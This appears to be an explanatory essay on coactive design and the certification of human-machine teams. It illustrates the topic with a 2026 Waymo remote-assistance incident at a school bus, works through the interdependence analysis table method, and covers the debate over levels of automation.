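# Coactive design of human operators and autonomous systems as a basis for trust and certification

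## What coactive design and certification are

Coactive design is a method for building teams of people and machines. Designers first identify how an operator and a machine rely on each other during a shared task, then use this to work out what each has to see, know and control. Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on evidence, that a system meets the requirements for its use. The two come from different professions, but both have to account for the people who are still involved in the operation of many machines called autonomous. An authority that examines only the machine misses how it and the person interact.

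On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. The car stopped, ahead of every other vehicle on the road. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what followed. The car's software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

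There was no crash. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so ordinary drivers can commit the same violation. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published.

An examiner who tested only the car would have found that it stops for school buses, as it did here. Testing only the agent might have shown that the agent can nearly always tell a flashing red light from a dark one. Neither test would show what pictures the agent had on screen, whether the agent could answer "can't tell", or whether the software compared the "No" with its own camera images. The NTSB's account doesn't settle any of these points either. They are facts about the arrangement between car and agent, and the outcome may well have depended on them.

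Waymo says the arrangement protects against bad answers. Its *Advice, not control* (2026), posted the month after the incident, explains that the company's agents do not watch the cars continuously but respond to requests from the software, which can use or reject their advice. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports how seven companies answered questions about this kind of work. All seven assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his staff cite the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. All seven also refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so an outsider can't tell how much of the driving depends on it. The report is a critic's document, and some of its other complaints, such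 as the one about agents with foreign driving licences, may have nothing to do with Austin. But its criticism on this point is justified, because the software could have rejected the answer and still acted on it.

A month earlier, Waymo had filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, because its cars would stop for a school bus and then set off again too soon. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), every affected vehicle already had the corrected software. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. NHTSA has not yet established why. At least one incident involved a remote agent's answer, and testing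 how well the software drives by itself would not have caught that problem, but it would be wrong to assume that remote agents caused the other incidents.

### Where coactive design comes from

The exchange in Austin is close to what the developers of coactive design had in mind, though the NTSB does not use the method's vocabulary. The lead author, Matthew Johnson, is a former naval aviator who has worked since 2002 at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a research institute in Pensacola. He proposed the approach in his doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, according to a speaker's biography from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. His regular co-authors are Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich at IHMC, Catholijn Jonker and Birna van Riemsdijk at Delft, and Maarten Sierhuis, who moved between several Californian research laboratories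 in those years.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) introduced the approach by name, although the term is usually dated to 2011, including by its originators. *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), a 2010 workshop paper published the following year, states the central principle that the interdependence of the participants is a critical factor in the design of the system. A magazine article, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), brought the idea to a wider engineering readership. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) then presented the full method, with a worked example from a robotics competition.

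In their 2014 article, Johnson and colleagues addressed a practical problem with treating robots as teammates, as roboticists had started to do. Social scientists had found that good teams have clear roles, communicate well and keep each other up to date, but these findings did not specify what an engineer should put in a control algorithm or on a screen. Johnson and colleagues wanted a procedure for translating the language of teamwork into things that engineers can build. They started from the linguist Herbert Clark's notion of joint activity, in which what each party does depends on what the other does over a sustained sequence of actions. Coactive design is organised around this interdependence. Designers ask, for each piece of the work, whether the parties can observe, predict and direct one another well enough to get it done.

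In Austin, the software and the agent depended on each other, even though their joint activity was limited to one question and one answer. The software needed the agent to read the bus's signals, and the agent needed the software to provide a usable view of the bus and a question that a person could answer from that view.

### What an autonomous function is

A function is something a system does to achieve a goal, such as staying put while a school bus loads. Engineers call a function autonomous when the machine does it without human intervention, but this definition is hard to apply. In their magazine article, Johnson and colleagues distinguish two senses of "autonomous". Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine can operate without outside help. A robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a whole room is quite self-sufficient. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A Mars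 rover closely directed by NASA's engineers has little of it.

If Waymo's description is right, the Austin car was highly self-directed, since nobody could order it to move and it could disregard advice. It was less self-sufficient, at least at that moment, because it requested help with something as basic as whether a bus had its signals on. Waymo classes the system as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. As the NTSB summarises the definition, a Level 4 vehicle handles all aspects of driving without human intervention, within specific areas or conditions. A single level on this scale can't show that the car was more self-directed than self-sufficient.

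The article goes further and argues that autonomy is a relationship between a machine, a task and a situation, rather than a property of the machine. Its example is the Urban Challenge, a DARPA race for driverless vehicles. A car that could complete the course was fully autonomous with respect to the course, but might have been useless for fetching groceries. A car that could follow a road but not cope with traffic was "semiautonomous", but became fully autonomous once someone redefined the task as following an empty road. Nearly any machine is autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. If this is right, as it seems to be, certifiers can't sensibly certify a machine simply as autonomous. They have to specify the function, the conditions, and whatever help the machine will call on.

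### Verification, validation, certification and the safety case

People outside engineering often treat verification and validation as synonyms. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need. A system can pass verification and fail validation if its specification doesn't match what users need in practice.

Suppose a specification requires a car that is unsure whether a bus's signals are active to ask a remote agent and act on the reply. If the agent wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on, the car would pass verification. It would fail validation, because the children at the kerb need the car to stay where it is. More testing against the same specification would never reveal the fault.

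Certification is a decision made after verification and validation, using the evidence they provide. Who decides, and when, varies by country and industry. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator steps in later through recalls, as it did with Waymo. In many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Aviation authorities also approve designs in advance, under their own rules.

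A safety case is a document that connects the evidence to the decision. It presents a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It usually starts with a broad claim, such as "the car is safe around school buses", and breaks it into claims small enough for a test or an analysis to support. One of these might be that the software rejects wrong advice. The seven companies made a similar claim to Senator Markey. In a safety case, they would have to support it with evidence, and the Austin incident would count against it.

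This form of argument is now entering the law on driverless cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, stresses that the rules are based on a safety case instead of a single pass mark for performance. One part of the package, a draft regulation on vehicle approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the official notice.

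The role of the person who assists the vehicle remotely is much less settled in these rules. The working group's plans, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, list remote assistance among the items that the first version does not address. The draft regulation still refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination, according to an April proposal covered in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The experts could not agree on what "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a further proposal would state that the drafters intended no difference between the two terms and that this is a developing area.

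Some authorities have already set their own rules for remote operators. A paper by DGITM (2024), the transport directorate of the French government, notes that European Union rules from 2022 define a remote intervention operator and set safety requirements for the work, and that a French decree distinguishes the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures. A new California law, in force from July 2028, sets rules on where remote drivers sit and how they are licensed, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Regulators therefore do address the human side, but a licence does not establish whether a person can answer a particular prompt correctly, from particular pictures, in the few seconds available.

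### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. A parent who lets a child cross in front of a driverless car trusts the car, or the company behind it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify that trust. People can trust a system that lacks these properties, or refuse to trust one that has them.

Reliance concerns what people do rather than how they feel. With 70 agents for 3,000 cars, Waymo's staff rely on the software to drive between prompts, whatever they think of it.

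Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a system to what the system can do in the situation at hand. Overreliance is relying on it for more than it can do. For example, someone who assumes that the software will reject any wrong answer may take less care to give a right one. Underreliance occurs when an operator overrides or switches off a function that would have done the job better, and takes on extra work as a result. The same operator can make both mistakes in one shift, because a system that performs well on a dry, clear road may perform badly in low sun. Calibration does not guarantee safety, since a passenger can rightly distrust an unsafe car and still be at risk while riding in it.

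In Austin, the software relied on the person, which is less familiar than a person relying on software. The designers had to decide how much weight to give a person's one-word answer against the car's own sensors. This is much the same problem as deciding how far a person should trust software, although "trust" is the wrong word for software's reliance on a person.

Trustworthiness alone isn't quite enough for certification, because an operator's reliance on the system is part of how it performs. If two groups of operators use identical software but only one group checks its output, their accident rates may differ. The trust of people who never use the system matters too. UN News lists stronger trust among governments, industry and the public as an aim of the new rules. A certificate can produce that trust, but whether the public's trust is justified depends on what the authority examined.

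### A design record as evidence

Can a record of how designers made operator and machine depend on each other count as evidence for a certifier?

For the Austin car, such a record would have had an entry for the task of deciding whether a bus's signals are active. The entry would state who can do this, who can back them up, what the agent must be able to see, and what the software does when the agent's answer contradicts the car's cameras. An examiner with that entry would at least know what to test. A more ambitious version of the idea is that the record itself should raise the examiner's confidence in the system, because a disciplined method produced it. But designers write these records, and they write down what they intend. Their intentions, like those of the seven companies that meant their software to ignore dangerous advice, may not match what the system does.

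The evidence comes from robot competitions, engineering projects, experiments and interviews. Competitions and projects can show that working engineers can use coactive design and that the machines they build with it perform under pressure. They are weaker evidence that the method caused the success, since a successful team may also have had better programmers or more money. Experiments are better for testing cause and effect. A researcher can change one thing, such as how much of the machine's reasoning a screen shows, and measure whether people rely on the machine more appropriately, though usually in a simulator and for only an hour or two. Interviews with operators reveal needs that no designer thought of, but they are weak evidence of how operators actually behave.

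A formal model is a mathematical description of a system, and it lets engineers prove that some bad state can never arise. The proof applies only to the model, though, and people are hard to model. A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm. A good one might have found "agent gives wrong answer, software accepts it" before any car hit a bus, but it cannot establish that the list is complete. Safety cases are closest to a certifier's daily work, because they show where a design record would fit in the argument and which claims it would have to support. Even a persuasive safety case is less direct evidence than an authority having read such a record and given it weight in a decision.

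## Designing for interdependence instead of dividing tasks

A record of how operator and machine rely on each other is useful only if its writers and readers mean the same thing by "rely". Everyday usage is ambiguous, since a driver "depends on" a car, a colleague and the weather in different ways. To avoid this ambiguity, Johnson and colleagues defined a few terms in order in their 2014 article, starting with what one party can do alone.

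### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Capacity is everything a party needs to perform an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. For example, a robot that fetches a can of soda has to plan a path to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door and pick up the can. It has to know where the refrigerator is and how to recognise the right can. It also needs enough battery charge, and enough speed if someone wants the soda within 30 seconds. A robot that managed all this in the morning may lack the capacity by the afternoon because its battery has run down.

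A party is dependent when it lacks a capacity that the activity requires in a given context, and independent when it has that capacity. Neither definition involves other parties, so a robot that needs to open a refrigerator but can't is dependent even if no one else is present.

Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the complementary relationships through which the parties to a joint activity manage its dependencies, whether essential or optional. Under this definition, parties can be both independent and interdependent, since two who could each do a job alone may still do it better together. Later slides by Johnson and colleagues show a progression from dependent to independent to interdependent. Work on autonomy can make a machine independent, but making it interdependent also requires work on teamwork.

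Each relationship has a reason and a remedy, and the remedy usually creates a new need. For example, a blind person who wants to walk through a town may get a guide dog. The person's inability to see is the reason for the relationship, and the dog's guidance is the remedy. But having the dog means that the person now needs a way to control where it leads. Meeting that need may take a further relationship, which can create yet another dependency.

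Remote assistance for driverless cars has the same structure. The Austin car handled its uncertainty about the bus by asking a person, which created new needs, such as protection against a wrong answer. An assessment that gives credit for the remedy is incomplete unless it also examines those needs.

Johnson and colleagues use "complementary" to mean that each side contributes something and that the contributions fit together. An engine supplies a cargo wagon with motion, the wagon supplies the engine with room for cargo, and the coupling between them has to match. The engine needs the wagon only because their shared job is to move cargo.

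The wagon's need for an engine is a hard dependency, because the job fails if nothing meets it. Soft dependencies are chances to do the job better. For example, one person tells another "I'm running late" or "Watch your step", offers to pick up a prescription on the way past the drugstore, or mentions that it has started to rain. The work could go on without any of these. The terms are slightly inconsistent, since the article defines dependence as a lack of capacity and then says that soft interdependence does not stem from such a lack. The distinction is still useful because a test of whether a team can complete a task will expose an unmet hard dependency, but the team may pass while neglecting every soft one.

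Johnson and colleagues suggest that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they handle soft interdependence. They offer this as an observation from their own work, without data.

### Observability, predictability and directability

These relationships only work if the parties can understand and influence each other. Johnson and colleagues say this takes observability, predictability and directability (OPD). Earlier researchers had named all three as things automation needs to be a good team player. In the 2014 article, Johnson and colleagues add a way to derive specific requirements from them and insist that each applies in both directions.

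Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status visible to others, along with what one knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It also covers the other party's ability to notice and interpret the signals. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, give the example of a later model of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which lets its owner observe it by sending a map of clean and dirty areas and a message when it has finished. Machines are much worse at observing people. A phone does so in a limited way when it uses its owner's position and heading to decide what to show, as does a Tesla when it warns a driver whose hands have left the wheel.

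Predictability means that a party's actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own. The same Roomba tells its owner how long a job will take. The machine also has to anticipate the person, as a robot arm must when it passes a part to a worker whose hand is still moving. Predictability can come from a prior agreement or from a model of how the other party behaves. That model may be only what an operator has learned in training about an element on the screen.

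Designers can't always add predictability afterwards with a better display. The original Roomba cleaned by bumping into things and setting off in a random direction, so there was no route for anyone to predict. Its makers had to replace the cleaning algorithm with one that plans a path. That made the machine more efficient and let the owner see, anticipate and schedule its cleaning.

Directability is the ability to influence what another party does and to be influenced in return. It includes commands, suggestions, and even information that one party shares expecting it to change what the other does. A machine directs a person in this sense whenever it gives a warning.

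The best illustration in Johnson and Vera is a planning tool that NASA's Ames Research Center introduced in 2002 for its Mars rovers. Engineers entered hundreds of activities and constraints, pressed a button marked "Plan All", and received a schedule that packed in as much science as the rover's resources allowed. They hated the tool, which they called "the blender", because it rearranged everything and they could hardly check or change the plan. When they asked for a way to pin activities in place, specialists in human-computer interaction added one, then realised that the engineers mainly wanted the software to stop moving things around. Eventually a new algorithm fixed the problem by optimising the plan while disturbing the engineers' own placements as little as possible. An engineer could now direct the planner by putting an activity where it seemed to belong. Vera has led the development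 of mission software at NASA, so this is an insider's account, but it shows why directability may have to be built into the algorithm as well as the interface.

Designers can also provide too much OPD. An operator who receives every sensor reading may miss the one that matters, and a machine that accepts corrections at every step may never finish. Johnson and colleagues therefore tell designers to aim for sufficient OPD, which means enough for the relationships they have decided to support. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it fails if the designers overlook a relationship. The system can then pass verification by meeting every requirement on their list, yet fail validation because the operator lacks necessary information.

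### From Fong's robot to a two-way model

Coactive design grew partly out of an earlier system much like Waymo's remote assistance. For his 2001 thesis on collaborative control, Terrence Fong built a robot that could ask a person for help while navigating. When it was unsure about an obstacle, it sent a picture to a handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The person might have to judge what the robot was seeing ("Are these rocks?") or decide what it should do ("Can I drive through?"). If the person took too long to answer, the robot decided for itself.

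Fong's model was unusual because it represented the robot's perception and reasoning separately, so a person could step in at either point and make one judgement on the robot's behalf. He called this closing the loop. If designers treat a robot as a sealed box, a person can only give it orders and watch the results. Johnson and colleagues regard Fong's model as one of the best accounts of people and machines working together, and they extend it in several ways.

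The most important change from Fong's model is that the coactive model treats the person as a full actor who senses, interprets, plans and acts. The machine can help the person with any of these. Fong's model includes the answers the person supplies but not how the person arrives at them. The person and the machine need not be equally capable, but the designer has to ask the same questions about both.

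Johnson and colleagues also extend the help beyond perception and reasoning. Telling a friend that a local shop has the book she wants supports her sensing, and holding a door open supports her acting. A contribution of one kind can change a process of another kind, as when a new observation overturns a plan. They also separate teamwork from taskwork. A musician who can play a piece alone has mastered the taskwork, but playing it as a duet also requires listening, matching tempo and giving cues. They define the interface between human and robot as everything that lets the two observe, predict and direct each other, including parts of the robot's own algorithms.

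In the Austin case, a designer using Fong's model is largely done when the car asks a clear question at the right moment and the answer affects what it does. A designer using the coactive model would also ask how the agent could make a mistake and what the car could do about it. For example, a flashing light may be dark in any single frame, so the car might send a few seconds of video, point out the stop arm, or reply that its own camera data conflicts with the agent's answer.

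### The objection to dividing tasks

Coactive design is also an argument against the older practice of dividing a system's tasks between people and machines, known as function allocation. Engineers have long used lists of what each does better to decide which tasks go to which. One such list, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, gives inductive reasoning and judgement as human strengths, and quick responses and precise control of great force as machine strengths. In supervisory control, people assign tasks to machines and then monitor them. Adjustable autonomy lets the division change while the system is running. Levels of automation, which Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, rank systems by how much the machine decides and does without the human.

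Johnson and colleagues object that dividing tasks leaves out the coordination between them. They cite the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon's remark that, if one takes the problem of assigning tasks literally, problems of coordination disappear. An engineer could assign "drive" to the car and "read the signals" to the agent, and the chart would look complete even though it didn't account for a wrong reading. Adjustable autonomy doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to work out what to adjust, when to adjust it, and how the change will affect everything else. Several of the group had themselves worked on adjustable autonomy for years. In a 2011 magazine article, they had already called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex human-machine teams.

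They connect this with the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take a person's place and leave the rest of the system as it was, only cheaper or more accurate. In practice, the substitution changes everyone else's work too. Johnson and colleagues credit the wording to a 2002 paper by Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods, while Johnson and Vera credit it to a paper Woods wrote with Sidney Dekker the same year. The 2014 article also refers to an experiment by the group in which design choices affected a team's performance.

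The US Navy's littoral combat ship is Johnson and Vera's main cautionary example. Its designers expected so much automation that the ship could nearly sail itself, leaving a small crew free for the mission. The crew was about 55 sailors, above the target of 45 but roughly a third of a frigate's. But those sailors needed 18 months of training instead of six, their average age was 30 instead of 21, and the ship could not use junior sailors. It achieved about a third of a frigate's mission goals. According to Johnson and Vera, the automation worked as promised, and the fault lay in requirements that left out the crew. They admit they have no data on how much effort went into teaming, and a third of the output from a third of the crew is not obviously a failure of teamwork. The figures on training and seniority are better evidence, because they show how much the automation had changed the remaining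 work.

They conclude from cases like this that more capable machines need more skill at working with people, contrary to the common assumption that machines need people less as they improve. One of their comparisons is now out of date. In 2019 they thought it significant that Tesla, which had designed for a driver from the start, had been selling cars for years, while Waymo, which had designed its cars to need no driver, had no commercial product. Waymo now has a large fleet on the road, but its cars still rely on remote agents, which fits the paper's broader claim that projects aiming at full automation end up needing human collaboration.

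Some readers objected to the suggestion that AI researchers had neglected this. Four of them, Philip Cohen, Barbara Grosz, Candace Sidner and Liz Sonenberg (AI Magazine, 2019), replied in a letter headed *The Case for Teamwork* (2019) that they and many others had been making the same case for three decades and had produced theories and computational models of teamwork. Their complaint is about who deserves credit and does not dispute the objection to function allocation.

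### The defence of levels

One defence of levels of automation is that critics judge them by a purpose they were never meant to serve. According to Sheridan's textbook, he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and did not intend to guide design. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan repeated this in 2018, but also named the US regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that don't suit their context. The defence therefore applies to the original scale, but not to the use of levels to design or approve a car.

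A 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* carried a fuller argument. David Kaber, an engineer who had developed his own levels of automation, opened it with an article that acknowledged many of the criticisms. He proposed making levels more detailed, so that each would describe how operators are likely to respond. For example, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber thought that Level 3 driving, or conditional automation, should involve the human more than the industry's definition does, particularly in navigation and monitoring.

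The sharpest reply came in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear plants. They report that Kaber defended keeping levels because they are handy and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had trained pilots to use rigidly defined levels. Several airlines dropped the definitions because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in combinations that don't fit a single ordered scale. Jamieson also describes a workshop on automated oil drilling where the speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

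Other contributors took positions in between. Sheridan doubted that function allocation could ever become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Johnson and colleagues had similarly predicted in 2014 that choosing mechanisms to meet OPD requirements in their own method would remain more art than science. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises the other replies. Neelam Naikar objected that levels record who does what, when designers also need to know who can do what. Mica Endsley kept levels as one variable in a broader model. According to the abstract of her *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the model addresses the problem that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of what is going on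 and less likely to be able to take over.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens defended levels of automation as useful for prediction. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that refining his model of the trade-offs could address some of Kaber's concerns. The model includes what he and his colleagues call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people perform better and have less work as long as the automation functions. When it fails, they perform worse than people who had less automation, because they have lost track of the situation. For example, a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should be faster and more accurate when the aid works, but should perform worse when it is wrong than a surgeon with a less automated one.

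Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this prediction with a meta-analysis of 18 studies that found both the benefit and the drawback. This is the best reply available to defenders of levels of automation. It also weakens the charge that they believe in the substitution myth, since the lumberjack effect is a claim that automation changes how people perform.

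The weakness of these studies is that most tested only students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that just four of the 18 included anyone else, and that those four show almost no consistent effect. They then analysed data from licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator, where greater automation of the operating procedures did not worsen the handling of failures and appeared to improve awareness. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was the wrong test, because a valve in the plant failed while the automated procedures kept working, and there was no reason to expect a working aid to make a valve failure harder to handle. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. These are good objections to the nuclear study, but evidence from complex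 work is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open there.

### What is still in dispute

Even if the lumberjack effect holds everywhere, a designer can conclude from it only that a highly automated system will need a good way of handling failures. It doesn't identify what the operator has to see when the automation goes wrong, which is where coactive design starts. The two camps nearly agree here. Slides published by NASA, which follow Wickens's approach, propose that transparency can reduce the harm from failures without giving up the benefits of automation. Transparency in this sense is much the same as observability from machine to human.

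Kaber suggests that designers use levels of automation to compare possible allocations while forming the concept, then use coactive design for detailed design, prototype tests and operation. This is practical advice, but it gives coactive design a smaller role than it seems to. Johnson and Vera argue that interdependence should determine what the automation is like. If a team has already chosen the automation by level, coactive analysis can only patch the result, much as the first repair to the Mars planner did.

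Levels remain in use, partly because people outside engineering can understand them. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) combined an eight-level NASA scale with reusable patterns of teamwork for an uncrewed naval vessel, aiming to give engineers, commanders and policymakers a shared vocabulary. They showed experts one pattern in which the crew delegates tasks, one in which it delegates goals, and one that mixes levels across the stages of a decision. The experts judged that the mixed pattern best reflected operational, regulatory and technical realities, but they were assessing designs on paper, and crew performance was not measured. The work suggests that levels can serve as a common language, although a vessel with mixed levels has no single level for an authority to write on a certificate.

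Designing for interdependence and dividing tasks are more similar in method than the arguments about them suggest. Johnson and colleagues also begin by breaking the work into tasks, and their analysis table also shows who could perform each one. They add who could help and what that help would require. Experiments are needed to test whether this produces safer systems than careful task allocation with a transparent display, because neither the 18 studies nor the Navy's ship can settle the question.

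## How the interdependence analysis table assigns roles

Designers who use coactive design fill in an interdependence analysis table, which looks like a spreadsheet with coloured cells, to record who could do each piece of work and who could help. The table lists the ways a team could do the work but doesn't automatically give anyone a role. The designers then choose which of these ways the system will support.

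The table is part of a method that Johnson and colleagues divide into three processes. In identification, designers work out what the task requires, who can meet those requirements, and what the parties would have to observe, predict and direct to help each other. In selection and implementation, they choose and build mechanisms that meet those needs, such as a camera view, a message or a change to an algorithm. In evaluation of change, they check how each new mechanism affects the rest of the system, and may return to an earlier process as a result. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis that used the method to guide its interfaces for writing and supervising a robot's behaviours, calls identification the most complex of the three.

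### Listing the work and the possible teams

Identification starts with an ordinary task analysis. Designers break the task into subtasks, as finely as they choose, and write them in the left-hand columns. For the soda-fetching robot, one subtask might be opening the refrigerator.

The table lists the capacities each subtask requires. Older forms of task analysis also included the knowledge and reasoning behind a job, but this column adds sensing, perception, decisions and physical action. A subtask may need several capacities, and each gets its own row because a helper may be able to contribute to one but not another. For example, someone on the sofa can tell the robot which can to take but can't help it grip the can.

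The remaining columns describe possible teams, called alternatives. Each alternative is a group of columns, starting with the performer, who has the main responsibility for the work, followed by the supporters, who might help. Designers create further alternatives by changing the performer. With one robot and one person there are two alternatives, since either can perform with the other's support. Columns can stand for named individuals, categories or roles.

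In coactive design, designers may keep both the human and the machine as possible performers of a task and let the team switch between them, whereas function allocation would choose one. This is useful when neither is fully reliable. Designers also have to know the conditions the team will work in, because a robot that moves easily around an office may be unable to move on a muddy hill.

### What the colours mean

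Designers then colour every cell. There are four colours, and each means one thing in a performer's column and another in a supporter's.

| Colour | Performer's column | Supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Help could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | The performer needs this help |
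| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues give examples of most of these. As a performer, a robot is green for finding its way around an office without assistance, yellow for recognising a coffee mug if it sometimes fails, and orange for lifting an object heavier than its 50-pound limit. It is red for opening a door if it has nothing to open one with. As a supporter, a person is yellow for helping the robot recognise mugs, and orange for supplying the extra strength to lift the heavy object. A robot that can work out the shortest route much faster than a person is green as that person's supporter.

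The colours are easy to misread because they mean different things for performers and supporters. In a performer's column they range from able to unable, while in a supporter's column they show what difference the help would make. Orange therefore marks a supporter whose help the performer needs, not a weak supporter.

### Reading the colours in pairs

A performer's colour shows whether there is a limitation, and a supporter's colour shows whether the supporter can help with it, so designers read the two together. The definitions imply the following meanings for some of the most common pairs.

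| Performer | Supporter | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | The performer works alone |
| Green | Green | Optional relationship: help could save time or effort |
| Yellow | Yellow | Optional relationship: help could prevent some failures |
| Yellow | Red | The performer sometimes fails and this supporter can't help |
| Orange | Orange | Required relationship: the work can't be done without help |
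| Orange | Red | This pairing can't do the work |

Johnson and colleagues suggest looking for cases where one party lacks a capacity that another can provide, where one party is unreliable and another can make up for it, and where abilities overlap in a way the team could exploit. The first case produces a hard dependency, while the other two produce soft ones, which designers may decide not to support.

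A row without a usable supporter shows where the performer has to be reliable on its own. Johnson and colleagues had such a row for a walking robot whose operator saw and controlled it with a half-second delay. A person can't help a robot keep its balance at that delay, so the team put a lot of effort into making the walking algorithm reliable.

Calling a yellow pair "optional" is risky. The performer can do the job without help at least some of the time, but the colours don't indicate the consequences of failure. A robot that misidentifies one mug in ten and a car that misreads one school bus in ten would both be yellow. An engineer working on a dangerous system has to assess those consequences another way, such as with a hazard analysis, before treating any relationship as optional.

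### Fong's robot, worked through

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on the robot that asks a person for help with obstacles. Fong had developed its dialogue-based interface in *Collaborative Control* (2001) and tried the approach in several vehicle applications and a user study. The interface was more than a decade old when Johnson and colleagues filled in the table, so the example shows that the table can describe a good design, but not that it would have led anyone to that design.

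The robot can avoid obstacles by itself, but it isn't fully reliable at judging whether an obstacle is passable. To a simple range sensor, for instance, tall grass can look as solid as a rock. A person who sees the obstacle can often tell the difference. In words, the row looks like this:

| Task | Subtask | Required capacity | Robot (performer) | Person (supporter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Avoid obstacles | Interpret whether the obstacle is passable | Yellow: able, but not fully reliable | Yellow: can make the judgement more reliable |

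This is a yellow pair, so the relationship is optional. The designer could leave the robot to manage alone and accept some unnecessary detours, or spend the time on improving its perception. Fong chose to let the person help, and the requirements follow from that choice:

- **Observability.** The person can't interpret an obstacle without sensing it, and is somewhere else. The robot therefore has to show it to them.
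- **Directability.** The person's judgement is useless unless it can change what the robot does.
- **Predictability.** The robot has to ask whenever it needs help, before it proceeds, so that the person can count on being asked.

Fong's handheld computer met all three requirements. The image of the obstacle met the observability requirement, and the yes-or-no answer met the directability requirement because it determined what the robot did next. Because the question appeared every time the robot was unsure, the person didn't have to watch continuously. Johnson and colleagues judge this solution clearly sufficient but note that others would have been too. For example, the robot could have asked its question aloud and let the person draw a safe path on the image.

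The example ends there, but applying the third process would reveal more to address. The person now has to notice the question. Someone who helps several robots can attend to only one question at a time, so the software needs a rule for which to show first. The person also has to know how long the robot will wait for an answer, or may still be studying the image when it drives off. Adding the dialogue created this new predictability requirement.

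The row also covers only one alternative, with the robot as performer. If the person interpreted the image and the robot supported, the person would probably also be yellow, since a single flat image can hide a ditch. The robot might be able to help by measuring the obstacle's height or distance. The person would then need to see the measurement, and the robot would need a way to flag an interpretation that conflicts with it.

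For the Austin car, a row with the car as performer and the remote agent as supporter would produce the same requirements as Fong's. The question of how the car should check the agent's answer comes up only when designers reverse the roles, so they can easily miss it if they fill in only the alternative they expect to use.

### Choosing mechanisms and checking their effects

Johnson and colleagues judge a mechanism mainly by whether it meets the requirement. They also favour mechanisms that serve several relationships at once. For example, a robot that sends regular progress updates satisfies both a teammate who needs to know its current status and another who needs to know when it has finished.

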